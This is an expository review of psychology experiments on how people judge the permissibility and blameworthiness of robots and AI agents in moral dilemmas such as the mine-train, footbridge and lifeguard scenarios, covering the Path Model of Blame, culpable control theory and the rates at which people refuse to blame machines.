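# How people blame robots and AI agents for moral choices, and what justifications change

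## The mine-train dilemma and how people arrive at blame

When a robot or an AI agent (a program that picks and carries out actions on its own) makes a choice that harms someone, people who hear about it tend to judge whether the choice was permissible and how much blame, if any, the machine deserves. Psychologists and roboticists have studied these judgments in experiments since the mid-2010s, mostly by giving some participants a story about a human and others the same story about a machine. People seem to blame machines even though doing so can look irrational, since anger and punishment mean nothing to a machine. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) reviewed the experiments in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* and found that people have the same range of negative reactions to harmful machines as to harmful humans, sometimes more strongly and sometimes less.

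*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first direct comparison between a human and a robot. Its two online experiments, with 316 participants, used a short story set in a coal mine. A repairman inspecting the mine's rail system is at a control switch when he sees a train carrying four miners that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall, killing all four. If he throws the switch, the train will run onto a side rail and kill a single miner, who is wearing a headset against the noise of a power tool. Other participants read the same story with an advanced repair robot in place of the repairman. The robot was hypothetical, so any difference between how participants judged it and how others judged the repairman had to come from what they imagined.

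The story is a moral dilemma, meaning that every available option breaks some moral norm. Throwing the switch kills a person who was in no danger, while leaving it alone lets four people die who could have been saved. The single miner's death is a side effect of the rescue, because the plan would work just as well if the side rail were empty. Scheutz and Malle drew attention to this when they later wrote a harsher scenario in which the agent uses one person as the means of saving four.

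### Three judgments about one switch

Before the agent acts, a participant can make a norm judgment about whether it may, should or must not throw the switch. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, describes norm judgments as instructions. They concern intentional actions and usually come before the act, and people use them to teach, warn and persuade. They also tend to be all-or-nothing. In a billion-word collection of American English, "bad" appeared 216 times more often in phrases of degree ("how bad", "pretty bad") than in plain yes-or-no use, while for "permissible" and other norm words the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5.

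Once the agent has thrown the switch, the participant can judge whether doing so was morally wrong. This judgment still concerns the action, but it also depends on the agent's mental state. Malle notes that a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, unless he is pulling sea-urchin spines out of her foot. People also use the phrase "morally wrong" almost only for deliberate acts. In a random sample of 100 uses, at most one referred to something unintentional.

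A blame judgment concerns the agent, as in the question "How much blame does the robot deserve?" Blame comes in degrees, and an agent can be blamed for accidents as well as deliberate acts. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) observe that people can get away with calling something wrong without saying why, but that it is socially unacceptable to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." People who blame an agent must be ready to justify it with facts about that agent and the event.

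The mine dilemma provides some evidence that people distinguish between permissibility and wrongness. Of the participants asked about permissibility, 65 percent said that switching was permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 percent of the participants who learned that the agent had switched should have called the decision wrong, but 49 percent did. However, Malle cites other studies in which people rated actions almost identically whether the word was "wrong", "impermissible" or "blameworthy". Malle replies that those studies asked about acts already done and put every question on a rating scale, which may have pushed people to treat the words alike. That explanation is plausible, but as of 2021 no comprehensive comparison had tested it.

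This distinction matters for machines. Someone may think a robot must not throw the switch, yet blame it only slightly for doing so because it was trying to rescue four people. Researchers will miss this if they ask only what robots should do or only how much blame they deserve. Questions about "responsibility" are even harder to interpret. Malle and colleagues left the word out of their theory because researchers had used it to mean causing an event, having a duty, being a fit target of moral judgment and deserving blame. An agent can be responsible for an act in most of these senses without deserving blame for it.

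### Explanation, justification and excuse

Suppose the robot throws the switch, the single miner dies, and the foreman asks the robot why. The robot might answer, "I switched the train because I detected that its brakes had failed." This is an explanation, which states why the robot acted without claiming that the act was right.

The robot might instead give a justification, such as "I switched the train, and that was right, because one should save four lives even if doing so kills one person." It accepts the act as its own and cites a norm that is supposed to make the act right or permissible. A third possible answer is an excuse, such as "I should not have switched the train, but my camera failed to show me the miner on the side rail." In this case, the robot admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it.

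Law and philosophy have long distinguished justifications from excuses. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, frames the distinction in terms of control. People who offer excuses admit wrongdoing but claim they had less control than it seemed ("I couldn't help it"), while people who offer justifications point to what was good about an apparently harmful act. In common law, a defendant who argues a "choice of evils" claims that the chosen option was the most reasonable one available, and the mine-train dilemma presents such a choice with the alternatives spelled out.

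Explanations and justifications are harder to tell apart. "I switched the train to save the four miners" doesn't call the action good, but most listeners already believe that saving lives is good and will apply that norm themselves. To measure what a justification adds, an experimenter therefore has to compare it with an explanation that doesn't imply the norm.

### The Path Model of Blame

People use more information to judge blame than to make the other two judgments, and the Path Model of Blame describes how they combine it. Malle and colleagues proposed the model in 2014 with human offenders in mind, and researchers have since applied it to machines, in one case with mock jurors. The model's central claim is that people work through a short series of questions in order, and each answer determines whether they ask another question and which one.

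The series begins when someone notices that an event has broken a norm. This is easy to do. People on the autism spectrum do it reliably, and psychopaths recognise violations even when they have no emotional response to them. In the mine dilemma, a worker's death is enough to start the series.

Next, the observer looks for an agent who caused the event. If a rockfall had knocked the switch over, people might be sad or furious, but they would have no one to blame. In the story the robot moves the switch, so the causal link is plain. Malle and colleagues add that the agent must be eligible for moral judgment, a condition that matters a good deal for machines. The norm must apply to the agent, and the agent must be able to understand norms, remember them and change its behaviour in light of them. Infants do not meet this condition. Some participants think that a robot does not meet it either,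 so they stop at this step and decline to judge the robot at all. This refusal is called moral disqualification.

For the rest, the question is whether the agent acted intentionally. Adults ordinarily understand an intentional act to involve a desire for an outcome, a belief that the act will lead to it, an intention to act, the skill to carry it out and awareness of doing so. People usually make this judgment quickly. In the story, the robot recognises what will happen on each track and then decides, so participants who accept that description will call the switching intentional, whether or not they think machines really want anything.

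If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons, which is when a justification can affect blame. Selfish or vengeful motives increase blame, while a wish to serve a greater good, or a belief that one is acting in self-defence, can reduce it to very little. A robot that throws the switch to save four people has a justifying reason. If it did the same thing to the same miner to protect the mining company's trains, observers would probably blame it far more.

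According to Malle's later review, a justification lowers other people's blame only if it upholds norms they share or has good consequences they find credible. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of the mine dilemma, including the robot's reason, and still assign different amounts of blame because only one of them accepts that a machine may sacrifice one life to save four. The review also says that when people grant humans and machines different justifications in a dilemma, the difference appears in their blame judgments but not in their judgments of what the agent should do.

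In the model, observers consider an offender's reasons whether or not the offender states them. A participant who reads that a repairman diverted the train will assume he did it to save the four, so hearing him say so adds little. If people find a robot's reasons harder to guess, which the model does not address, a stated reason could do more to change their minds.

The other branch covers harm the agent caused unintentionally. Suppose the robot had backed into the switch while inspecting it. It would have had no reasons for moving the switch, so observers would ask whether it should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. They would blame it only if they answered yes to both. Duty often follows from role. Studies of human organisations found that people higher in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and receive more blame when those outcomes occur. Capacity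 is both mental (foreseeing the harm) and physical (being able to stop it). People tend to judge duty first because it takes less information. But knowledge can also create duty, because an agent that knows about a risk has to take special care. A robot with excellent sensors might therefore face a stricter standard than a tired repairman.

The robot's camera excuse belongs on this branch. The robot is claiming, in effect, that it did not foresee the death of the miner on the side rail and so could not have set out to avoid it. If the foreman believes this, he will ask whether the robot should have checked the side rail, or could have, instead of whether four lives outweigh one. An excuse and a justification thus raise different questions, and evidence that supports one may not support the other.

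The mine dilemma does not fit neatly into either branch of the model. The robot throws the switch intentionally, but it foresees the miner's death without seeking it. Blame for the decision to switch depends on the robot's reasons, while blame for the death alone could depend on whether the robot had a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so. The robot plainly had the capacity, since it could have prevented that death by doing nothing. Malle and colleagues insist that one must specify exactly which event people are judging before the model can predict anything. That demand is fair, but it also gives a defender of the model some freedom to pick the event that fits the results.

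People judge inaction through the same steps as action. Malle and colleagues treat omissions as events that already imply an agent, so observers go straight to asking whether the inaction was intentional. A robot that weighs the options and leaves the switch alone has acted intentionally, perhaps because it refuses to kill. If the robot freezes instead, its inaction is unintentional, and observers ask whether it had a duty to act and the capacity to do so. The 2015 participants blamed the robot more than the repairman for not switching, and in the model that difference could arise at several steps.

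### Evidence for the order of the steps

By 2014, decades of research had shown that each ingredient affects blame, but the tests of the whole sequence came from Malle and colleagues' own laboratory. In one set of experiments, participants read about a bad event and could ask any questions they liked to work out who or what was to blame. Their questions came in the predicted order. When they knew only that the event had happened, they mostly asked about its cause. Once they learned that an agent had caused it, they asked about intent, and once they learned that the act was intentional, they asked about reasons. If the event was unintentional, they often asked whether the agent could have prevented it, though they also asked for background details. The order held when experimenters instead offered pieces of information and gave participants two seconds to accept or refuse each one, so the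 sequence does not seem to depend on slow deliberation.

Another experiment tested whether people judge accidental and intentional acts by separate routes. Participants read a sentence such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and gave a first blame rating. Then they received one more fact. Some facts fitted the accident reading, such as whether Eric could have prevented the injury. Others gave Eric's reason for doing it, so participants had to reclassify the act as intentional and judge it on that basis. People were slower to update their blame when they had to reclassify the act. They stayed slower even when the experimenters made such reversals far more common than ordinary updates, so surprise alone does not explain the delay.

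People skip steps when a story answers several questions at once. The mine-train story names the agent, shows the causation and strongly implies the intent. This makes it useful for comparing humans with robots, because it limits where a difference in blame can arise. The cause of the death is the same in both versions, so if participants blame the robot and the repairman differently, they probably disagree about whether a robot is a fit target for blame, which norms apply to it, or how good its reasons are.

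### Culpable control

In the Path Model, an observer collects the facts and then blames, whereas in Alicke's culpable control theory the observer has already begun to blame while collecting them. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, called the first kind of theory "blame-late" and the second "blame-early".

Alicke accepts that people look at much the same facts. They assess whether the agent acted freely and on purpose, how far the act caused the harm, and whether the agent wanted and foresaw the result, and from this they judge how much control the agent had. But people also react, quickly and with little awareness, to everything else in the story, including how terrible the outcome was and whether they like the person involved. A negative reaction makes them want to blame, which affects how they interpret the facts. They may demand less evidence than usual,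 exaggerate the agent's control, or look for information that supports the verdict. Alicke calls this blame validation. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) restate the idea more strongly in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, arguing that blame validation can overwhelm people's tendencies to mitigate blame and forgive.

In the best-known demonstration, participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home on a slippery road where something obscured a stop sign. Some read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, others that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine saw the driver as more of a cause of the accident and the road as less of one, even though what he meant to hide had no obvious effect on how the cars collided.

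A later experiment looked at how people search for evidence. In its scenario, a subway passenger felt threatened by four teenagers who asked him for money, fired two shots and killed one of them. Participants learned either that the teenagers were gang members with a history of robbery and assault or that they were star athletes collecting for their football team. Two witnesses favoured the prosecution and two the defence, and participants could read the testimony of three of the four. Of those who thought the victims were athletes, 75 percent chose to read more of the prosecution's side, compared with 40 percent of those who thought they were gang members.

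On this theory, a participant who finds the idea of a robot killing a worker repellent would start from that reaction. They might decide that the robot could surely have sounded an alarm, or that it threw the switch too readily, though the story includes neither detail. By the time they heard a justification, they would already be inclined to resist it. "One should save four lives even at the cost of one" could even count against the robot by making it seem cold. Alicke does allow that clear evidence limits the effect. Most people excuse someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, however much they dislike the result, and participants are less able to invent faults when a story rules out every alternative.

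### What would separate the two theories

Malle and colleagues object that the cocaine study never asked participants what they assumed about the driving. Participants may have assumed that a man hiding drugs drives faster and less attentively than a man hiding a present. If so, they were using the motive as evidence of how he drove. Much of the research on both sides has the same problem, because people who read a sparse story search every detail for clues about cause, intent and care. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, add that laboratory studies rarely have a correct amount of blame against which to measure a bias. They suggest using the community's standards, so that a person blames too much if others would reject the blame as unwarranted.

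Some findings are evidence against a general wish to blame. In studies about a homeowner who shoots and kills a presumed intruder, participants blamed the homeowner more when the victim was his daughter's boyfriend than when the victim was a burglar with a long criminal record. But in the studies with a control group that learned nothing about the victim, participants typically blamed the homeowner no more in the boyfriend version than in the control, and less in the burglar version. A wish to blame should have produced the opposite pattern. A meta-analysis also found a correlation of only .17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, so the influence of outcomes is small on average.

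The sharpest contrast so far comes from experiments on how people revise their blame. If people want to blame, they should raise their blame in response to aggravating facts more readily than they lower it in response to mitigating ones. Across four studies, Monroe and Malle found that participants lowered their blame for good reasons about as readily as they raised it for bad ones, and ended at the same average level as people who had received all the information at once. This is hard to reconcile with Alicke's claim that mitigating circumstances reduce blame more when people hear them early. However, the transgressors were human, and short written descriptions of offences may not provoke the strong feelings that culpable control theory is mainly about.

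Other critics doubt that the choice is so stark. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judgments of cause and blame may influence each other as people imagine how things could have gone differently. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, raise cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Malle concedes in a 2021 review that people can process information carefully and still be open to motivated reasoning, because they have considerable leeway in deciding what someone could have known or done.

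A decisive experiment would measure people's first reaction separately, before it turns into blame, and then track their inferences about cause, intent and reasons as they form. Malle names this as the most direct evidence, but none existed in 2021. A simpler test, which Malle and colleagues proposed in 2014, is to vary a detail that makes the agent dislikable and see which judgments change. For example, one could give half the participants a repair robot whose repulsive appearance has no bearing on how it makes decisions. If the wish to blame comes first, those participants should judge its causal role, its intent and the worth of its reasons all more harshly. If the Path Model is right, blame should hardly change, or should change only through whichever component participants thought the robot's appearance was relevant to.

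The timing of a justification offers another test. The robot could state its reason before or after participants learn that the miner on the side rail has died. On Alicke's account, the robot should receive less blame if it gives the reason early, whereas on the Path Model the final level of blame should be the same in both cases, provided that participants have heard the same reason and believe it.

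## Whether people treat a machine as something that can be blamed

People often apply rules to machines without blaming the machines for breaking them. A lift must not move with its doors open, but when one does, the tenants call an engineer and get angry at the landlord, not the lift. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, argue that a norm judgment about a robot presupposes only that the robot can follow the norm. Norms are a kind of rule, so robots already come fairly close to meeting that condition.

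Blaming a robot for an accident also presupposes, as in the Path Model, that it could have prevented the harm. To blame it for a decision, such as throwing the switch in the mine, people have to think that it can weigh conflicting reasons and make its own choice. For this second condition, choice capacity, Komatsu and colleagues cite Monroe, Dillon and Malle's *Bringing Free Will Down to Earth* (2014), a study of people's ordinary concept of free will and its role in moral judgment. In 2021 they thought that robots had some elements of these capacities but not all of them. Whether participants believe the robot has these capacities matters for the experiments, because someone who thinks it had no choice should refuse to blame it whatever it did.

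### How researchers find the refusals

Participants rate blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible". They can't reject the question on the slider, so someone who thinks the robot chose well and someone who finds it absurd to blame a robot both end up at zero. Researchers therefore also ask participants to explain in a text box why the robot deserves that amount of blame. The first participant might write that the robot's choice saved four people, and the second that it's just a robot or that the programmers should be blamed.

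Komatsu and colleagues counted an answer as moral disqualification if the participant denied that the robot had moral or mental capacities or shifted the blame to its designers. A keyword program sorted the answers, and two of the researchers checked the results. In the first experiment, the program and the researchers agreed on 96 percent of answers. In the second, they agreed on 92 percent of the Japanese answers, but agreement corrected for chance was only .69, where 1 is perfect, so a fair number of these answers must have been difficult to classify.

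"Blame the programmers" is probably the hardest answer to classify. It can mean that a robot can't be blamed at all, or only that the programmers deserve a larger share of the blame. Some participants may also find the question absurd but still give a sensible answer about the four miners, and the people classifying the answers can't identify them. The published rates are therefore best read as rough estimates.

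The American rates come from three online experiments in Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). The experiments again used mine dilemmas, most of them with drawings of the agent, which was a man, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. Komatsu and colleagues recalculated the disqualification rate from these data and got an average of 32.0 percent among 516 participants. In their own first experiment, 39 of the 240 Japanese participants who read about a robot (16.3 percent) disqualified it.

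The researchers had predicted a lower rate of disqualification in Japan, where people supposedly see robots as more like humans. But the samples they first compared came from separate studies, years apart. When they later ran the same experiment in both countries at once, the gap shrank, with rates of 18.7 percent in Japan and 25.1 percent in the United States. The samples still differed, since the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 and the Americans were paid online workers with an average age of about 37. The Japanese participants also credited robots with more capacity to think and feel, but this did not account for the difference in disqualification. Culture may well matter, but these data do not isolate its effect.

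Splitting the rates by question shows a steadier pattern. Malle and Scheutz asked participants to explain their judgments of wrongness and then of blame. Komatsu and colleagues asked about permissibility and then blame.

| Experiment | Disqualified the machine when explaining wrongness or permissibility | Disqualified it when explaining blame |
|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first (US) | 16.9% | 35.5% |
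| Malle and Scheutz, second (US) | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| Malle and Scheutz, third (US) | 11.8% | 23% |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first (Japan) | 7.1% | 15.4% |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second (Japan and US) | 4.6% | 18.2% |

In every experiment, participants were at least about twice as likely to reject the machine when the question was about blame. I would expect this if blame presupposes capacities that norms do not. Question order might explain part of the difference, since blame always came last and participants had longer to grow doubtful. I would be surprised if order explained all of it, but none of these experiments tested this by reversing the questions.

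### What excluding them does to the averages

Suppose a third of participants don't accept that a robot can be blamed and enter zero, while the rest give it 45 points on average. The group's mean is 30. If everyone gave the repairman 45, people would seem to blame robots less, even though two thirds of them judged the robot and the repairman alike and the rest declined to judge the robot.

In Malle and Scheutz's first experiment, participants who saw a single picture of the agent gave the mechanical robot 27.8 points of blame and the man 38.7. The difference disappeared once the researchers removed the participants who had rejected the robot as a target of blame, many of whom had rated it zero.

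Excluding participants who rejected the machines as targets of blame has less effect on comparisons between acting and failing to act, because their zero ratings in both conditions partly cancel out. Those comparisons hardly changed in the first and third experiments. In the second, however, participants rejected the machines more often after inaction than after action, so keeping these participants in the sample would lower blame for inaction in particular.

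Excluding people who reject the idea of a robot as a moral agent can also bias the comparison. Nobody rejects the human repairman as a moral agent, so only the robot group loses participants. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, the American robot group fell from 307 to 230. Those who remained had accepted the idea, and they may differ in other ways from the people who read about a man, such as how much they trust technology. Reporting the results with and without the exclusions, as Malle and Scheutz did, seems the best available approach.

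### A robot that cost people twenty dollars

Participants only imagined the mine robot, but in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates spend 15 minutes, one at a time, with a humanoid robot named Robovie. The session ended with a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize, and Robovie wrongly told each student that they had not won. It claimed that they had found only five objects, Deccan Herald reported, and most of them argued with it. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

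In the 50-minute interviews that followed, 65 percent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine. The remaining 35 percent is close to the American disqualification rate, but this may be a coincidence, because an interview and a text box measure different things. Also, with only 40 students, the true share who would hold Robovie accountable could plausibly be anywhere from half to four fifths.

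The students had lost something themselves, unlike readers of the mine story. But human operators in another room were controlling Robovie, as Time pointed out, so the experiment shows how people respond to a robot that appears to make its own mistakes.

### What participants think the machine knew

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people attribute a guilty mind to a machine. Their 513 American participants read about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether a dry season left many local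 people ill or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

Participants attributed knowledge and desire to the robot about as much as to the man and the company. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might be speaking loosely, as when someone says that a thermostat "knows" the room is cold. They showed participants four phrasings on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information, and that he was aware. If people meant the word metaphorically, they should have preferred the quotation marks or the cautious wording for the robot, but they did not.

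This result is weaker than it looks because half the versions of the story included the words "Jarvis knows this". Participants who agreed that the robot knew were partly repeating what they had just read.

A companion experiment largely answers this objection. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 participants that Jarvis, now always a robot, was aware of a 20 percent risk of pollution. The experiment varied how capable Jarvis was. The simplest version had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield but not pollution or human health. The second also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people think and feel. The third also had something like emotions. For instance, it had learned "distress" by association with a low battery.

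Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people at risk, although the story described it as aware. They also blamed it much less than the other two robots, even though they judged all three robots' actions about equally wrong. Adding quasi-emotions changed neither the knowledge nor the blame judgments. Kneer and Stuart conclude that the threshold for blame is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think and feel. That may be right, but the second robot also gained language and the concept of human health, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these three abilities.

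In the original study, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which reverses the usual effect of outcomes on blame. Stuart and Kneer call this result astonishing. They favour the explanation that when there are real victims, people look for a human who is "really" responsible, to avoid a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly responsible. The effect was significant only when the robot knew about the pollution, and then barely (p = .047). The questionnaire also had no free-text question, so participants could not explain their ratings. If more of them decide that a robot can't be blamed once someone is hurt, and so give it the lowest rating, the average would fall even if everyone else blamed the robot as much as before.

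### Agency and experience

Psychologists who study mind perception (how people judge what kind of mind something has) often use two dimensions that Gray, Gray and Wegner proposed in 2007. Agency covers planning, remembering, self-control and telling right from wrong. Experience covers feelings such as fear, pain and joy. People usually rate humans high on both, and machines in the middle on agency and low on experience.

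Some people who say robots can't be blamed write that a robot has no moral emotions or conscious thought, and others write that it only follows its program. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across nine studies that people do not want machines to make such decisions, partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. These findings do not show which missing part of the mind matters more.

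In *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022), 625 British participants read about "Alice", who was either a human or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. They rated how wrong, harmful and intentional her actions were in nine scenarios. In one, Alice digs through a grave she has not noticed. In another, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian.

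From these ratings the researchers estimated how wrongness (W) depends on harm (H) and intention (I), each running from 0 to 1:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- Machine with low agency: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I
- Machine with high agency: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

For a terrible accident (H = 1, I = 0), the formulas give a wrongness of 0.37 for the human, 0.58 for the low-agency machine and 0.41 for the high-agency machine. People largely forgive a human for harm nobody intended, but hold it against a simple machine. They treat a machine that can plan and act almost as they treat the human. The gap between the human and machine formulas, averaged over all combinations of harm and intention, was 0.0675 for low agency and 0.0298 for high agency.

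Zhang and colleagues left experience out of these formulas because they kept only effects that held up in two versions of their analysis, and no effect of experience did. Some reached significance in one version, so a small influence remains possible. The experiment measured wrongness rather than blame, but its result agrees with Kneer and Stuart's finding that quasi-emotions added nothing. Together, the two studies suggest that people care more about whether a machine can understand and choose than about whether it can feel. The Gradient's philosophical essay *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends a similar position, that future military robots could be blameworthy even though they would lack the capacity for pain.

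### Blame and punishment, online and in the laboratory

Punishment may be different, since it normally works by making someone suffer. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), a small humanoid robot told the mine story as its own, saying that it had left the switch alone and four people had died. It reported this flatly to half the participants, while for the others it looked down, its eyes glowed blue, and it said that it felt guilty and ashamed. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much blame and punishment the robot deserved. An American sample of 108 and a Dutch sample of 106 watched videos online, and another 106 people sat in front of the robot in a Dutch laboratory.

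On average, online participants rated the robot higher for blame than for punishment, although the title suggests the opposite. The Americans gave it 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment over the miners' deaths, and the Dutch gave it 2.59 and 2.18. The title is based instead on a statistical model of who gave high ratings. Online participants' views of the robot's agency and capacity to feel predicted how much they wanted to punish it but did not reliably predict how much they blamed it. The direction of the relationship with punishment is hard to establish. The more the Americans thought the robot could feel, the more they wanted to punish it, once the model accounted for what they would have done at the switch. In the Dutch sample, the relationship depended on how much agency participants saw in the robot.

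In the laboratory, neither perception predicted blame or punishment. Lee and colleagues conclude that participants were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. I think that goes too far, because people could still have blamed the robot even if these perceptions didn't predict who blamed it more. Participants who grew angrier or more disgusted during the session tended to give more blame and more punishment (correlations between .26 and .40).

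If the laboratory did make people more lenient, one possible reason is that participants there had met the experimenters in person and may have hesitated to condemn their robot, whereas online participants were anonymous. Kahn's students had also met their robot face to face, yet most of them held it accountable. This may be because Robovie had just cost them $20, while the robot in the Dutch laboratory was describing the deaths of fictional miners.

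### Whether a blame rating is really blame

"Blame" has a weaker sense in everyday English. A driver can blame the brakes for a crash without thinking that the brakes did anything wrong. Someone who gives the mine robot 30 points might therefore mean only that it played some part in the miner's death.

Participants seem to have meant more than that, because facts about the robot's mind affected their ratings. Stuart and Kneer found that blame depended heavily on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, though the same fertiliser went on the same fields either way. In the companion experiment, three robots did the same thing, and participants blamed the simplest one least. The students in Kahn's study held Robovie more accountable than a vending machine, which can also cost people money. In the mine studies, about 30 percent of people dismissed the idea of an artificial moral agent, but most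 of the rest explained their blame for humans and machines by the same considerations: how many lived and died, what was permissible, and whether the agent had a choice.

This evidence rules out the possibility that the average participant uses blame to mean only causation. Participants may still mean different things by it, and a single rating could combine moral criticism, causation and a sense that the machine is defective. A better questionnaire would ask about causation separately and let people answer "this cannot be blamed". It could also include a control story in which a faulty automatic switch diverts the train, to measure how many points people give to something no one considers an agent.

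How people think about a machine may also depend on what they compare it with. Scheutz and Malle had participants judge both a human and a robot in their harsher version of the dilemma. Of those who judged the robot first, 33 percent called its decision to sacrifice the miner wrong, compared with 24 percent of those who had just judged a human for the same decision. The researchers speculate that people judge the decision itself when they see the robot first, but consider what kind of agent made it when they can compare the robot with a human. If so, experiments that show each participant only one agent may understate how many people doubt that a robot can deserve blame.

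### Language-model agents

Attitudes may have changed since these experiments, and most of the participants imagined robots with bodies. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (*Cognition*, 2025), 156 adults overwhelmingly denied that a humanoid robot had a mental life or moral standing. Children were more willing to grant both, though older children less so. But moral standing is about whether people can wrong a robot, and people could deny a robot moral standing and still blame it.

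Published figures on how many people reject language-model agents as targets of blame are hard to find, and older results suggest opposite answers. In the illustrated part of Malle and Scheutz's third experiment, 45 percent of participants rejected the stationary AI system as a target of blame, compared with 26 percent for the two robots, which suggests that people would be reluctant to blame software without a body. But language-model agents converse fluently and can discuss what people think and feel, much like the robots that Kneer and Stuart's participants were willing to blame.

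## Which norms people apply to machines

Someone who finds it absurd to blame a robot can still have a view on whether it should throw the switch. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) call it a "value fork" when people think an AI agent and a human should act differently in the same situation.

In the mine-train experiments of 2015, participants thought it more permissible for a robot than for a repairman to sacrifice one miner to save four. Psychologists call that choice utilitarian because it aims at the best outcome, and call refusing it deontological because the refusal follows a rule, in this case the rule against killing an innocent person. The results seemed to show that people apply different norms to robots and humans, and that they expect robots to be utilitarian.

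The finding that people apply different norms to robots and humans has not held up well. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Malle and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, that people held humans and robots to similar norms across thirteen studies of trolley-style dilemmas. Awad and colleagues found in 2018 that people across the world want self-driving cars to save the greater number, but this is evidence of a separate standard for machines only if the same people want human drivers to do something different.

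### Killing as a side effect and killing as a means

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and the agent can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. This is harsher than the mine dilemma because the victim's death is the means of the rescue, while the single miner's death is only a side effect. In *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, Chu and Liu (2023) asked participants what humans and robots should do in the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Participants applied similar, utilitarian norms to both agents in the switch dilemma, but in the footbridge dilemma, more of them thought that a robot should act than that a human should.

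This is the best remaining evidence that people expect robots to make utilitarian choices. Perhaps people are reluctant to demand that a human overcome the horror of pushing a stranger to their death, but think a robot has no comparable horror to overcome.

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) did not find this difference. In that study, 194 students read that a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" either had or had not pushed the person, and rated how permissible that was on a 100-point scale. Pushing averaged 38 points and not pushing 63, with no overall difference between human and AI. The gap between pushing and not pushing also did not differ significantly between human and AI (p = .068), but the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Half of the students had to picture a computer program pushing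 someone off a bridge, and all of them rated what the agent had already done, whereas Chu and Liu's participants said what it should do.

The same team's results for the switch are inconsistent. In their first experiment, 195 students found the AI's behaviour as permissible as the human's. In their third, which PsyPost reported in *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants thought diverting the trolley was less permissible for the AI than for the human, the reverse of the 2015 result.

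### Rescuing the innocent or the many

In both of these dilemmas, the agent saves more lives by acting and follows the rule by doing nothing. People may therefore want the robot to throw the switch because they dislike the thought of it standing idle in an emergency, not because acting saves more lives. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Innocence over utilitarianism* that a robot that does nothing may make people wonder why anyone gave it the job.

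Sundvall and colleagues wrote a dilemma in which doing nothing is not an option. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two motorboaters, but not all three. Participants read whom the lifeguard rescued, then rated statements such as "The decision is morally acceptable" on seven-point scales.

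The first experiment had 216 Finnish-speaking participants. They approved of the robot's decision one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two motorboaters, even though this meant saving fewer people. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant.

The next experiments varied the robot. Participants judged an android more harshly for rescuing the motorboaters whether or not the story gave it a human-like capacity to decide for itself. They judged a floating drone more harshly only when it had that capacity. In each of the first three experiments, the difference between how people treated the robot's choice and the human's was only just significant (p = .040, .042 and .038). The difference disappeared in a fourth experiment, which had one drunk motorboater instead of two, but returned in a web survey of about 19,000 people.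 The other seven experiments had 3,752 participants in total.

When all the victims were equally innocent or equally at fault, the pattern reversed, and participants judged the robot harshly if it saved the smaller number. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm is most prominent in the situation. If so, people may think both lifeguards should do the same thing but forgive the human more readily for doing something else. The experiments cannot settle this, because participants rated a decision the lifeguard had already made and never said what the lifeguard should do.

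### Scarce resources and life support

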